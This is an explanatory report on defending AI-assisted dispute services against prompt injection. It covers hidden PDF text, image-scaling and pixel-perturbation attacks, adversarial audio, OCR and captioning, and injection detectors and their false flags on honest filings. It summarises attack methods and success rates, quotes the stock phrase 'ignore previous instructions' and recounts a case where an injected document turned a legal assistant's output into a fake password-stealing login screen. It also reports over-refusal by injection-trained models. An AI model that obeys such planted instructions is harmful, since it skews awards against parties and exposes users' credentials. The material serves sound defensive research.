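Cleaning up the characters comes first, because every later step searches or compares them. Unicode normalisation replaces variants of a character with one standard form. A strict version called NFKC turns full-width letters and circled numbers into ordinary ones. It also turns "1½" into "11⁄2", so a landlord who reported scratches along 1½ metres of wall would seem to be claiming for 5½. NFKC doesn't change zero-width characters or Cyrillic look-alikes, so software has to remove the zero-width characters using a separate list and find the look-alikes by searching for words that mix alphabets.

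The next step is to rebuild the document from its visible content. The software checks all the text in the file, keeps what a person could read on the page and sets aside the rest, along with metadata and comments. Rules for what counts as visible are hard to write. White text is legitimate in a dark table heading, so the software has to compare each word with its background. A minimum type size has to allow footnotes, and a party who knows the minimum can use slightly larger type. The CNJ therefore recommends keeping the size, colour, contrast, position and layer of each passage with its text, so that software and human reviewers can tell what was visible.

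Software can avoid most of these rules by comparing the text visible on the page with the text extracted from the file. It draws the page as an image, as a screen would, and reads the text in that image with optical character recognition (OCR). Any passage that appears in the extracted text but not in the OCR text is suspicious, however the party hid it.

If extraction finds 120 words in the landlord's PDF, OCR finds 90, and the 30 extra words are consecutive, they are almost certainly hidden text. But OCR also makes mistakes, so the software has to tolerate small mismatches. If it ignores runs of four words or fewer, it will miss the four-word phrases that Raina and colleagues found could raise the scores a model gives. An operator can avoid this by giving the model only the OCR text and using the extracted text just to find what is missing from it. This also keeps out short hidden phrases,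 unless they are too faint for a person to see but not for OCR to read. However, OCR can misread a digit and turn 700 euros into 100. Text inside a photograph also still gets through, which the next section covers.

A service can also refuse formatted files for statements. A statement that the tenant types into a plain text box has no colours, layers or comments, so only the Unicode tricks remain. Converting a formatted file to plain text afterwards does not have the same effect, because it makes white text look like all the other text. According to Sagin, the state court of Rondônia lists such conversion among its defences. A clerk who reads the converted text will notice a hidden instruction, but if nobody reads it first, the model still receives the instruction. Elliott's paper filings are safer in this respect because a scan picks up only what is visible on the page. Invoices and photographs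 cannot go into a text box, so a service that accepts evidence also needs to render files.

### Canonicalization for grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* combines several of these steps in a design for research funders. The software converts every submission to one standard form, a process called canonicalization. It first computes a hash of the original file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. It then reads all the layers of the file, keeps the human-readable text and section structure, removes invisible characters, and computes a second hash of the result. It also flags unusual amounts of white space, the same clue that exposed Elliott, and metadata that contains instructions in ordinary language. Its findings go into a sanitization report that stays with the evaluation.

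The two hashes protect the applicant as well as the funder. If an applicant suspects that the funder dropped an inconvenient passage, an auditor can run the same cleaning software on the original file and check whether the second hash matches. This only works if the software always gives the same result, so a service that relied on OCR would have to keep the exact version of the OCR software it used. The design is a proposal with no measured error rates. Kemal Bicakci, who proposed it, concedes that no set of rules can list every way of hiding text, and that nobody has formally verified the cleaning step.

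### What the tests found

Some of the best measurements come from scientific peer review, where authors have hidden instructions in real papers in case a reviewer uses AI. In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran 5,600 experiments with conference papers published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78 per cent of cases and Gemini in 86 per cent. Instructions had more influence near the start of a paper, which is where Elliott put one of his, directly under the caption of his motion. These rates are far higher than those in the newest models' system cards. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is a good reason for operators to run their own tests with hidden text in actual files.

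The researchers add that conference organisers could detect AI-written reviews with the same technique, by hiding their own lines in the papers. Elliott's supposed audit resembles this, except that he had a stake in the result and no authority over the process.

*PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool that detects hidden prompts by comparing versions of a document's text. Its developers tested it on 93 PDF files and 26 web pages. These included 18 scientific preprints already known to contain hidden prompts, as well as files, some of them CVs, that the developers found by searching for phrases typical of such prompts. The tool found at least part of the hidden prompt in every file that had one and flagged nothing in the others.

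Even with a perfect score on n files, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. At most 101 of the 119 files were clean, so the false alarm rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. The search method also favoured prompts with familiar wording, and a party in a dispute could phrase one differently. The tool may also find only part of a prompt. That is enough to alert a clerk, but an operator who deletes only that part could leave the rest for the model to read.

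None of these tests used dispute filings. The nearest example in legal work is a test that Jones Walker describes. Researchers at PromptArmor hid text in a document and asked Vincent, vLex's legal AI assistant, to quote from it. The answer covered the chat window with a fake login screen that would have sent the user's password to an attacker. vLex has since fixed the flaw. A dispute service that displays a model's formatted output faces a similar risk, in addition to the risk of a skewed award.

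### What cleaning costs an honest party

Many honest files contain invisible text. Scanning software often places a layer of OCR text behind the page image so that people can search it. The Louisiana appeals judge Schlegel points out in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* that a person then looks at the image while the computer reads the text. A rule that deletes all invisible text would leave the model nothing to read in a tenant's scanned inventory. Rendering the page and comparing its visible words with the text layer works better, because the two match in an honest scan. It would also catch a party who had altered the text layer. But poor scans have more OCR errors and so cause more false alarms, which would hurt people whose only copy is a phone photo of a creased sheet.

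Removing alternative text harms blind readers, because a party or arbitrator who uses a screen reader then gets photographs with no description. Alternative text has a legitimate use but is also a good place to hide text, so the operator could print it under the image as the party's own description, where the other side can read it and object.

Filtering out a list of forbidden characters designed for English can damage text in other languages. Standard Persian spelling uses a zero-width character between parts of some words, and several Indian scripts use similar characters to control the shape of letters. Removing the zero-width characters from a tenant's statement in Persian would misspell words and run some together. Replacing all Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters would scramble a statement in Ukrainian. Operators can allow such characters in the languages that need them and flag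 them only where they serve no purpose, such as in the middle of an English word.

Redactions are harder to handle. A party who draws a black bar over a bank account number may leave the number in the file underneath. The number stays hidden if the model gets only the rendered page, but a report listing all the hidden text for the other side would reveal it. Tracked changes pose the same risk, since a deleted sentence might contain the lowest offer the landlord would accept.

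### Keeping and disclosing what the software removes

The CNJ advises courts to keep suspicious text out of the material that goes to the model, record the technical reason, preserve the passage with its page number, and let a person review it.

Disclosure matters most to the other side. Spader compared hidden instructions to an ex parte communication, a message to the judge that the opponent cannot see or answer. A service that quietly deletes the text protects its own model, but the opponent never learns what happened. The opponent's tools may also be at risk. The Parauapebas lawyers said they were targeting whatever AI the defence might use. If a service cleans the tenant's PDF for its own model but forwards the original to the landlord, the landlord's lawyer may paste it into a chatbot without that protection. The service should send the cleaned version with the report, and release the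 original with a warning.

Keeping the original file can also protect an innocent person. The bar in Pará suspended both lawyers for 30 days. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports that one of them said she had no access to the case file before the judgment. Centrum.cz reports that the bar lifted her suspension after a technical check did not confirm that she had touched the electronic file. Such a check is difficult if the court has kept only a cleaned copy. Hidden text can also come from a template that a party copied in good faith. Sagin advises lawyers who suspect manipulation to preserve the original file without converting it.

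To protect redactions and private drafts, a service could tell both sides immediately that it has removed text, and from which page. It could then give the party who filed the text a few days to object before releasing it. A neutral person would have to rule on any objection, because a party whose filing contained a hidden instruction could claim it was a redaction.

The service also has to decide whether to tell the deciding model about hidden text. Galileu reported the technical facts without judging the conduct. The judge dealt with the lawyers separately, and their client still won part of his claim. An automated service could do the same by keeping the report away from the model that weighs the merits. A model given the report might discount what the tenant says about the wall because her file contained a hidden instruction, even though she could be right about the earlier marks. The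 landlord could reasonably reply that someone who hides instructions deserves less trust. If a service accepts that argument, it should say so in its reasons, so that the tenant can answer it.

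## What if the evidence is a photograph, a scan or a recording?

A service can catch a hidden line in a PDF by comparing the words on the page with the text in the file, but the landlord's four photographs have no text in the file to compare. A model with vision divides each photograph into small squares, and its vision encoder turns them into vectors, which the model processes together with the vectors for the words of the prompt. Audio models do much the same with short slices of sound. The photograph is never converted to text, so a filter has no characters to search or clean, and an operator cannot put a datamark between the words on a sticker in the picture. The same is true of a scanned invoice, which is a photograph of a page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDFs, warns that a detector that inspects only the embedded text may miss an attack in the page's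 pixels.

### Words that anyone can read

The simplest attack puts readable words in the picture, for example on a note propped against the wall or in an extra line at the top of a scanned invoice. Anyone who opens the file at full size can read them, though a busy clerk may mistake a small line at the edge of a scan for a letterhead. A service cannot simply delete all words from images, because a photograph of a text message may be the best evidence in the case.

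When a typed instruction conflicts with one in an image, models are more likely to follow the typed one. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models one instruction as text and a conflicting one in an image, such as to answer in French and to answer in German. The models followed the typed instruction between 2 and 300 times as often. They nearly always followed the instruction in the image when it was the only one, so they could read it. The researchers attribute the difference to training, in which developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely through text and use images mostly as things to describe.

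A persistent attacker can overcome much of that reluctance. In *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model repeatedly rewrote one line of text at the top of an image, guided by a score for each attempt, while the user asked an ordinary question about the image. The attack made GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro issue a harmful command to a tool in at least 47 per cent of cases. Earlier visual attacks succeeded in at most 18 per cent of cases on commercial models in the same tests. The command had to be exact, including the function name. Skewing an award may be easier because shifting a model's view of the wall does not require such precision, but the tests did not cover that.

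### Words that appear when the picture shrinks

Many systems shrink a large image before passing it to the model. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, and an attacker can use this to hide words that appear only in the small version. A person looking at the full-size image would see a busy texture, such as leaves or woven cloth.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues made 300 such pictures and showed them to four commercial models. They counted an attack as successful if a model reported the hidden words after the picture was shrunk but not at 512 pixels square. The attack succeeded 59 per cent of the time at 64 pixels, 18 per cent at 128 and 6 per cent at 336. A service that shrinks photographs to thumbnails is therefore much more exposed than one that keeps them large. Models that read the words did not necessarily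 obey them. When the researchers tested the pictures on two web-browsing agents, about 4 per cent of runs included an action of the kind the attacker wanted, compared with about 2 per cent for pictures from a simpler method. The researchers tested what models could read at full size and do not claim that people would miss the words.

*Chameleon* (2025) reports a much higher figure, 84.5 per cent, for a scaling attack that adjusts each picture after seeing the target model's response. Versions without this adjustment averaged 32.1 per cent. Zhao and colleagues finished their pictures before querying any of the four models, so their figures may understate what a party could do with repeated access to the service.

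### Changes tuned to a model

An attacker can also use a computer to find small changes to pixels or sounds that push a model towards a chosen answer. A person would notice nothing unusual, except perhaps a little grain in a photograph.

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, combined such changes with a very faint text overlay, changing no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. They had no access to the commercial models, so they tuned the changes on public image encoders and relied on the effect carrying over to them. On 100 questions with pictures, the attack produced a wrong answer chosen in advance 82 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5, 58 per cent with GPT-5 and 2 per cent with Claude 4.5.

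*Repeat-After-Me* disputes how much this attack threatens newer models, since it was among the earlier attacks that succeeded no more than 18 per cent of the time in a retest. But that retest required harmful commands or the disclosure of private data. A party to a dispute would need only a wrong answer to a question about a picture, such as "no damage visible", which is closer to what Ding and colleagues measured. Neither paper establishes how a current model would handle a tampered photograph of a wall.

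The results for recordings are worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, attacked 13 models that process sound directly, using changes to the recording that resemble the natural echo of a room. Average success ranged from 79 to 96 per cent across the kinds of misbehaviour they tried, even with user requests that the attack had not been tuned on. In one test, they succeeded 58 per cent of the time by altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip, and 89 per cent of the time by altering 30 seconds. If the landlord files a recording of his final inspection, a listener is unlikely to find an echo suspicious, because the flat is empty.

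The attacker needs the internals of the target model or a closely related one. This requirement is easier to meet than it may seem because companies publish some of their models. Audio tuned on public models also worked against voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, though less reliably when the agent used a different language model from the public one.

### Turning the file into text first

Software can transcribe the recording, read the scan or describe the photograph, so that the deciding model receives only the resulting text. The other side can check that text, and all the defences for written statements apply to it. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attributes OCR's continued dominance in business to its traceability, since OCR services report where on the page they found each word.

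Converting an image to text can make a model more likely to follow instructions in it. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in documents and gave them to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, in three forms. The model carried out the commands 71 per cent of the time as typed text, 42 per cent as an OCR transcript and 1 per cent as a page image. OCR errors explained little of the difference between the two text versions, since correcting them inside the command raised the rate by only about three points, too few to rule out chance. So an operator who gives the model only OCR text to keep out hidden words makes it more likely to follow visible commands, and still has to label the transcript as the party's text.

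An attacker can also target the model that transcribes the evidence. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) cites earlier work by Song and colleagues in which small changes to an image made OCR misread it. But if the transcriber is separate from the mediator or adjudicator, the attacker has to get past it and then influence the second model through ordinary words.

An honest party may lose more from captioning than from the other defences. A caption for the landlord's photograph might be "a hallway wall with several long scratches", which leaves out their depth. That may determine whether the wall needed a painter for 700 euros or a little filler. The captioning model has no information that depth is in dispute unless the operator includes it in the prompt. Even then, a caption that sounds sure about depth is only one model's reading of a flat picture, and neither the deciding model nor anyone who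 reads only the caption can check it against the photograph.

A transcript drops tone, pauses and emphasis. If the tenant had spoken her statement, her sarcasm about the landlord's sudden interest in the wall might read in the transcript as sincere praise for his diligence. Some of this loss may be welcome, since a service may not want to penalize people for sounding nervous.

Transcribers also make mistakes, and they make more of them with some speakers than with others. The usual measure is the word error rate,

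WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of invented words and N the number of words the person actually said. If the tenant says "I may have scuffed the hallway wall" and the software omits "may", the rate for that sentence is 1/7, or 14 per cent. The transcript now contains an admission that she did not make. A low error rate therefore does not guarantee that the errors are harmless.

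In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Developers have since replaced those systems, so the figures do not show how large the gap is now. A dispute service should test its own transcriber on people who speak like its parties and report the error rate for each accent and dialect, because a good average can hide a bad result for a minority. It should also let each speaker correct the transcript against the recording.

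### Leaving pictures as pictures

Models are less likely to follow instructions in images than in text, so Zhang and colleagues propose the reverse conversion, which turns all untrusted text into an image before the model reads it and keeps the operator's own instructions as text. An operator could do this with both statements in the deposit dispute without losing any words.

They tested it against attackers who revised their texts, including seven experts who spent 144 hours on it. On AgentDojo, the worst-case attack success rate fell from 83 to 31 per cent on GPT-5.4 mini and from 98 to 10 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5. The defence does nothing about attacks that start out as images, so it would help with the statements but not the photographs. It may also become less effective, because the researchers found that training a model on harmless instructions in image form shrank the gap, and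 developers who want their models to work from screenshots may train them that way.

Liu and colleagues show how much the benefit depends on the model and on what the attacker asks for. They compared commands that add a marker to the answer with commands that replace the answer altogether:

| Model | Add a marker | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% → 5% | 99% → 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% → 0% | 30% → 1% |
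| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% → 47% | 31% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% → 1% | 4% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5 | 2% → 0% | 1% → 0% |

*Success with the document as text → success with the document as page images, from Liu and colleagues.*

Replacing the answer is the closest of these to changing an award, and the defence barely helped Qwen there. The low figures also came from tests with fixed commands. In a separate test where the attacker could try eight candidates, Qwen's gap between text and images for adding a marker shrank from 37 points to 3, while GPT-5-nano's gap persisted throughout.

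Some models are also less accurate when they read page images instead of text. On the benchmark's original questions, all six models scored within 7 per cent of their results with text. On added questions that each required combining two passages, Qwen's score fell from 59 to 37 and GPT-5-nano's from 87 to 77, while three of the others lost nothing. Deciding about the wall also requires combining two passages, because it means comparing an inventory with an invoice.

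### Cleaning, checking and questioning the picture

An operator can save a photograph again in a compressed format, or blur it slightly, to try to destroy anything an attacker has hidden in it. Zhao and colleagues tested compression, resampling, blurring and random masking on pictures with hidden words that appear when the picture is shrunk. The attack succeeded 68 per cent of the time without a defence and between 67 and 69 per cent with one. They did not test photographs with finely tuned changes, against which these methods might work better. Blurring can also make evidence such as scratches harder to see.

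Cutting out a suspicious area works only if the software edits the picture itself. Liu and colleagues blocked Qwen from attending to the squares that contained a command, but only after the vision encoder had processed the page. The command still got Qwen to add a marker 47 per cent of the time, down from 53 per cent, because the encoder had already mixed the command into its encoding of the rest of the page. With typed text, the same blocking stopped the command completely.

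A better check against shrinking attacks is to resize the photograph exactly as the system will and show the small version to a person, ideally to the other party as well. The operator has to know what size the model receives. If the developer doesn't disclose this, the operator may be able to find out the size above which the system resizes images and shrink the file below it first. The small version also shows what detail is lost. Suppose a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shows two metres of wall. Each pixel covers half a millimetre, so a scratch one millimetre wide takes up two pixels. At 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers two millimetres, and the scratch becomes a faint tint. The landlord could then send a close-up.

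Zhao and colleagues automated a similar comparison. Their detector, ScaleGuard, reads each picture at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejects it if the small versions consistently contain text that the large one lacks. It cut the attack success rate from 61 to 24 per cent, and from 43 to 15 per cent after the attackers retrained once against it. It rejected none of 70 clean pictures in the first test, but with a sample that small the true false alarm rate could still be about 4 per cent.

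An operator can also isolate the picture, as with the quarantined reader for written statements, and have a separate model answer only fixed questions about it, such as whether the wall has scratches and how long they are. An attack can still make those answers wrong, as Ding and colleagues showed with a question about a picture. The questions also limit the evidence. If none covers old paint in the scratches, which would suggest that the damage predates the tenant, the deciding model won't receive that information.

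Warnings in the prompt did little to stop audio attacks. When Chen, Wang and colleagues added examples of attacks to one model's prompt, the attacks' success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. When they asked the model to check its own response against the user's request, it caught 28 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of honest recordings.

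Training has produced the best results for images. SecPO trains a model only on text attacks, but the protection carried over to pictures. Chen and colleagues report that the attack from *Repeat-After-Me* never succeeded against their model in up to 1,600 attempts per case, while its success rate against the undefended model and Meta-SecAlign was 77 to 100 per cent. Accuracy on questions about document images was 95.2 per cent, against 96.0 for the undefended model. Two of the researchers, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, worked on both the attack and the defence, so an outside test would be useful. Because the attack uses readable words, the result does not show whether the model would resist words that appear when an image is shrunk, or changes too small to see. Unlike captioning, training leaves the landlord's photographs as he took them.

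## Can detectors spot injected instructions, and whom do they wrongly flag?

After a service removes hidden text and transcribes scans and recordings, the resulting text may still contain instructions to the model. Before the deciding model receives this text, a detector labels the submission as containing an injection or not. The deciding model needs no retraining, and statements that pass reach it unchanged. The burden falls on honest parties whose statements the detector flags by mistake.

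### Four kinds of detector

The most common detector is a trained classifier, a small language model that learns from labelled examples of attacks and ordinary text. It scores each text between 0 and 1, and the operator usually flags anything above 0.5. Meta's Prompt Guard works this way. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) trained a similar detector, later renamed PIGuard, on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. A classifier responds to wording that resembles its attack examples, so it may miss an instruction phrased differently, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*.

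A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

If the model gives every token a probability of one in 30, the perplexity is 30. Meaningless strings found by automated trial and error score far higher, so long ones are easy to catch, but averaging can hide a short one. Adding four tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 to a 100-token statement with a perplexity of 30 raises the total only to about 36. The filter can score short stretches separately, but then it may wrongly flag a bank account number or a misspelt street name. An injected instruction in fluent English has an ordinary perplexity and passes the filter.

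DataSentinel, a 2025 method, tests what a text does to a model rather than how it is worded. It gives a detector model an instruction to repeat a secret code word, followed by the party's statement. If the code word is missing from the answer, something in the statement has probably overridden the instruction. Its developers trained the detector model to be easy to hijack, so that it would react to orders a sturdier model might resist. A tenant's statement can contain the word "ignore" without being flagged, as long as the model doesn't act on it. A study by He and colleagues found that an injection can escape detection if it lets the model repeat the code word first. An honest demand might also distract a model this easy to hijack, though that is a guess.

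PromptArmor, another 2025 method, which shares its name with the security firm that tested vLex's assistant, uses a general-purpose model to check texts for injections. If the model finds one, it quotes the passage and software deletes it. The method's developers reported false positive and false negative rates below 1 per cent on AgentDojo. A large model can consider a sentence's purpose, which a small classifier mostly cannot. But it has to read the hostile text, which can hijack it, and in a dispute it would be editing a party's evidence.

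### How often a flag is right

Suppose a dispute service receives 10,000 filings, of which 50 contain an injection. Its detector catches 90 per cent of injections and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest filings. It flags 45 of the 50 injected filings and 199 of the 9,950 honest ones, so about 18 per cent of its 244 flags are right. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

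where b is the share of filings with an injection, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45 per cent. Nobody knows the true value of b for disputes. If 500 of the 10,000 filings contained an injection, 70 per cent of the flags would be right, so the same detector looks much worse at a service with few attackers.

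*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does this calculation with measured error rates. The best detector wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary texts, but with one injection per 1,000 texts, only 7 per cent of its flags would be right. The assumed false-flag rate of 2 per cent may also be too low. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports 5.7 per cent for a system with several layers of defence, and most of the errors involved legitimate text that sounded like instructions. At that rate the service would wrongly flag 567 honest filings.

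Detectors are more likely to wrongly flag long filings. Many classifiers can take only 512 tokens at once, a little under 400 words, so the software splits a longer document into pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores too high. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of pieces, and its errors are independent, a chat log of 26 pieces has a 12 per cent chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.995²⁶).

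### What detectors do with honest text

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure over-flagging. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary text, picked out 113 words typical of attacks, such as "ignore", and had a model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339. The second version of ProtectAI's classifier, which is also open, flagged 43 per cent, and the commercial Lakera Guard flagged 12 per cent.

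To reduce such errors in their own detector, the two researchers fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as an attack. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. It then flagged 13 per cent of NotInject and caught 77 per cent of attacks. Newer safety models do better on NotInject, though the number of suspicious words still matters. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite flagged 1.8 per cent of sentences with one such word and 10.6 per cent of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none.

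A good score on NotInject may not carry over to real filings. Shire and Kim retrained a detector with 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples. Its false positive rate fell from 48 to 0.1 per cent on similar, specially written texts, but only from 31.4 to 31.0 per cent on real prompts about security or instructions that people had sent to chatbots. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, because the detector gave about a third of these harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more.

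The most useful test for a dispute service uses real legal documents. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) ran eleven detectors on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones. It also planted instructions to an AI reviewer in 60 contracts from each set and checked whether the detectors scored each altered contract higher than its clean version, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance.

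| Detector | Clean public contracts flagged | Planted order raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | 100% | 59% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43% | 52% |
| PIGuard | 12% | 80% |
| Horizon Labs | 12% | 89% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.2% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 5% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 0% | 100% |

*Results on the public contracts, from Heimann and colleagues. The second figure is a paired AUC, which measures ranking and not how many attacks the detector would flag.*

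The Horizon Labs detector, built for injections in documents, looks strong partly because it responds to added text of any kind. Its score also rose 73 per cent of the time when the researchers added harmless text. Prompt Guard 2 has a low false positive rate but is weak at detecting attacks. Five simple text patterns that the researchers wrote caught 22 per cent of the attacks and flagged none of the clean public contracts, and no detector beat them on both counts.

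The surrounding contract text explains some of the misses. An older ProtectAI classifier recognised three of four chatbot-style orders when they were tested alone, but flagged only 2 per cent of the contracts containing them. Orders written in contract language were even harder to detect. Seven detectors correctly passed most clean contracts, but none of these recognised more than two of the five orders in contract language, even when the orders were tested alone.

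The prompted models' results are encouraging, but Heimann and colleagues work for Ivo AI, which sells contract review, and nobody revised the attacks to get past the models. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) shows that prompting alone does not guarantee good detection. Wu and Maslowski had one model argue that a text was an injection, another argue that it was harmless, and a third decide, and compared this with asking a single model directly. They tested both methods with three small models, Gemma, Llama and Phi. The debate cleared more of the harmless NotInject sentences with Gemma (from 58 to 74 per cent) and Llama (from 91 to 95 per cent) and made no difference with Phi. But it also detected fewer real attacks from an email hacking competition with Gemma (from 96 to 74 per cent) and Llama (from 60 to 15 per cent), though more with Phi (from 17 to 26 per cent).

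Training the deciding model to resist injections, instead of using a separate detector, still leads to wrongful refusals. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that models trained with StruQ refused about 70 per cent of harmless texts containing words like "ignore" or "override", in a small test of 61 samples. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding a single such word raised refusals by 40 to 50 per cent, in both trained models and separate detectors.

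### Why honest statements in a dispute look suspicious

One of Shire and Kim's detectors is simple enough to show which words count most towards an injection score, and "disregard", "instructions", "concealed" and "hidden" are near the top. A tenant could legitimately use three of them in one sentence: "The landlord concealed the damp and gave me instructions to disregard the council's letter." On 250 texts from the European Court of Human Rights, that detector wrongly flagged about 25 per cent, as did a neural one on average. The neural detector's rate varied so much between training runs that its average is unreliable, but both detectors did far worse on legal texts than on medical or financial ones.

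Legal formality alone seems to have little effect on most detectors. Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 sentences that differed in one feature at a time. Changing "must" to "shall" barely moved most scores, and opening with a standard contract phrase sharply raised only ProtectAI v2's score. Opening with the stock order to ignore previous instructions raised most detectors' scores by more than half the scale. "The tribunal must order a full refund" is therefore probably less likely to be flagged than "please ignore the photographs", although both are proper requests.

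Quoted material is riskier. Suppose the tenant pastes in her messages with the landlord, and one of his reads "Ignore my last message, you can leave the wall as it is." This is an order containing "ignore", the most suspicious word of all, and if a PromptArmor-style filter cut it, she might lose her best evidence that he had agreed. A party who complains that the other side planted an instruction has the same problem, because the complaint has to quote the instruction. Shire and Kim's simple detector gave a score of 0.72 to a question about why a phrase telling a legal research tool to disregard its prompt was risky.

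Some people also file pseudo-legal formulas, such as "failure to rebut this statement within ten days constitutes your agreement", which they may sincerely believe have legal force. These formulas have none, but they resemble the claims of authority that a dishonest party might use to sway a model, so a detector sensitive enough to catch those claims would probably flag the sincere formulas too.

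### Second-language, dialect and self-represented writers

No one seems to have published a test of whether injection detectors wrongly flag submissions from second-language speakers, dialect speakers or people without a lawyer more often than other submissions. *PIDS-Bench* covers only English, and professional drafters presumably wrote the contracts in Heimann and colleagues' test.

Injection detectors may wrongly flag some groups more than others, as programs that claim to detect AI-written text have done. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven of these programs. On average, the programs wrongly labelled 61 per cent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Many such programs treat predictable text as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller, more predictable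 vocabulary.

The analogy with speech transcription suggests that an injection detector could do much worse for one group than on average, but not whether it would wrongly flag second-language writers more or less often than others. A perplexity filter flags unpredictable text, so a second-language writer's simple vocabulary would make a false flag less likely, while spelling mistakes, dialect grammar and words from another language would make one more likely. If second-language writers submitted a tenth of filings, and the detector wrongly flagged 8 per cent of theirs and 1.3 per cent of everyone else's, its overall false-flag rate would still be only about 2 per cent.

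Detectors may also wrongly flag people without a lawyer, because those who know that an AI will read their case may write to it directly: "Dear AI, please read all my messages before you decide." A lawyer would avoid this risk by addressing the tribunal. When Heimann and colleagues tested a harmless instruction addressed to a machine, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged it in 80 per cent of the private contracts, while Opus 4.8 did not flag it.

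### When the submission contains no instruction

All these detectors look for instructions, so they have nothing to find when a party instead writes a false statement for the model to believe. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* about police investigations, where a suspect controls most of what is on a seized computer. They distinguish evidence whose content misleads a reader from evidence that makes the reader act. DataSentinel can catch only the second kind, because a false claim does not stop the detector model from repeating its code word.

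In one experiment, researchers put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image, along with a note made to look like the output of an image classifier that had labeled the animals triceratopses. When an examiner asked whether the case contained any rhino pictures, the model said no and cited the note. The test does not isolate the effect of a false claim, since the note also included an instruction to disregard the earlier label. It was a single run on a small local model, and the researchers did not run any detector on the note. They base their point about detection on how DataSentinel works.

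A model can treat a sentence as an instruction when a person would read it as a claim. A clerk who reads "this file has been verified as irrelevant" will want to know who verified it, while a model may skip the file. In the deposit dispute, the tenant might write, "An independent inspector confirmed that the scratches were there before I moved in." If the inspector doesn't exist, the sentence is a lie, but a detector shouldn't flag it, because it would also flag an honest tenant who wrote the same words about a real inspector.

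Detectors do miss such claims in practice. Heimann and colleagues planted statements that asserted authority over the review without ordering anything, and the specialised detectors were close to useless on them. The prompted models caught some, partly because a contract has little reason to contain such a statement. That cue would probably help less with a party's account of a dispute, which consists largely of assertions.

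False claims do not always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite a study by Thornton in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models. In their own experiment, the model first received only text from the disk. When they also gave it the photographs, its output identified the contradiction between the photographs and the note.

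### What to do with a flag

Automatic rejection takes the least effort but is the worst response for honest parties. In the worked example, it would reject 199 honest filings to stop 45 injected ones, and a tenant whose statement is rejected near a deadline may lose her 1,200 euros by default. It also discards any valid case an attacker had. Cutting only the flagged passage can still remove evidence without the party noticing.

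Human review of all 244 flags would take about 41 hours at ten minutes each, which is manageable for a service with 10,000 filings. A stronger model could reduce the load by checking the flags first. When Heimann and colleagues had Opus 4.8 check everything that Haiku 4.5 flagged, false positives on the private contracts fell to zero, the system still caught 90 per cent of the planted instructions, and it cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for every document. The person who reviews the remaining flags should read each passage in context before seeing any score, because people tend to check a machine's result less carefully than their own work. Breitinger and colleagues include this tendency in their threat model but did not measure it.

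The service can also tell the party what it flagged and let them file again. The tenant could then explain that the order in her statement is a quotation from the landlord. But an attacker would also learn which wording failed, and repeated attempts defeated the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. A service could allow only one new filing and have a person read it, so that the attacker learns little about the detector.

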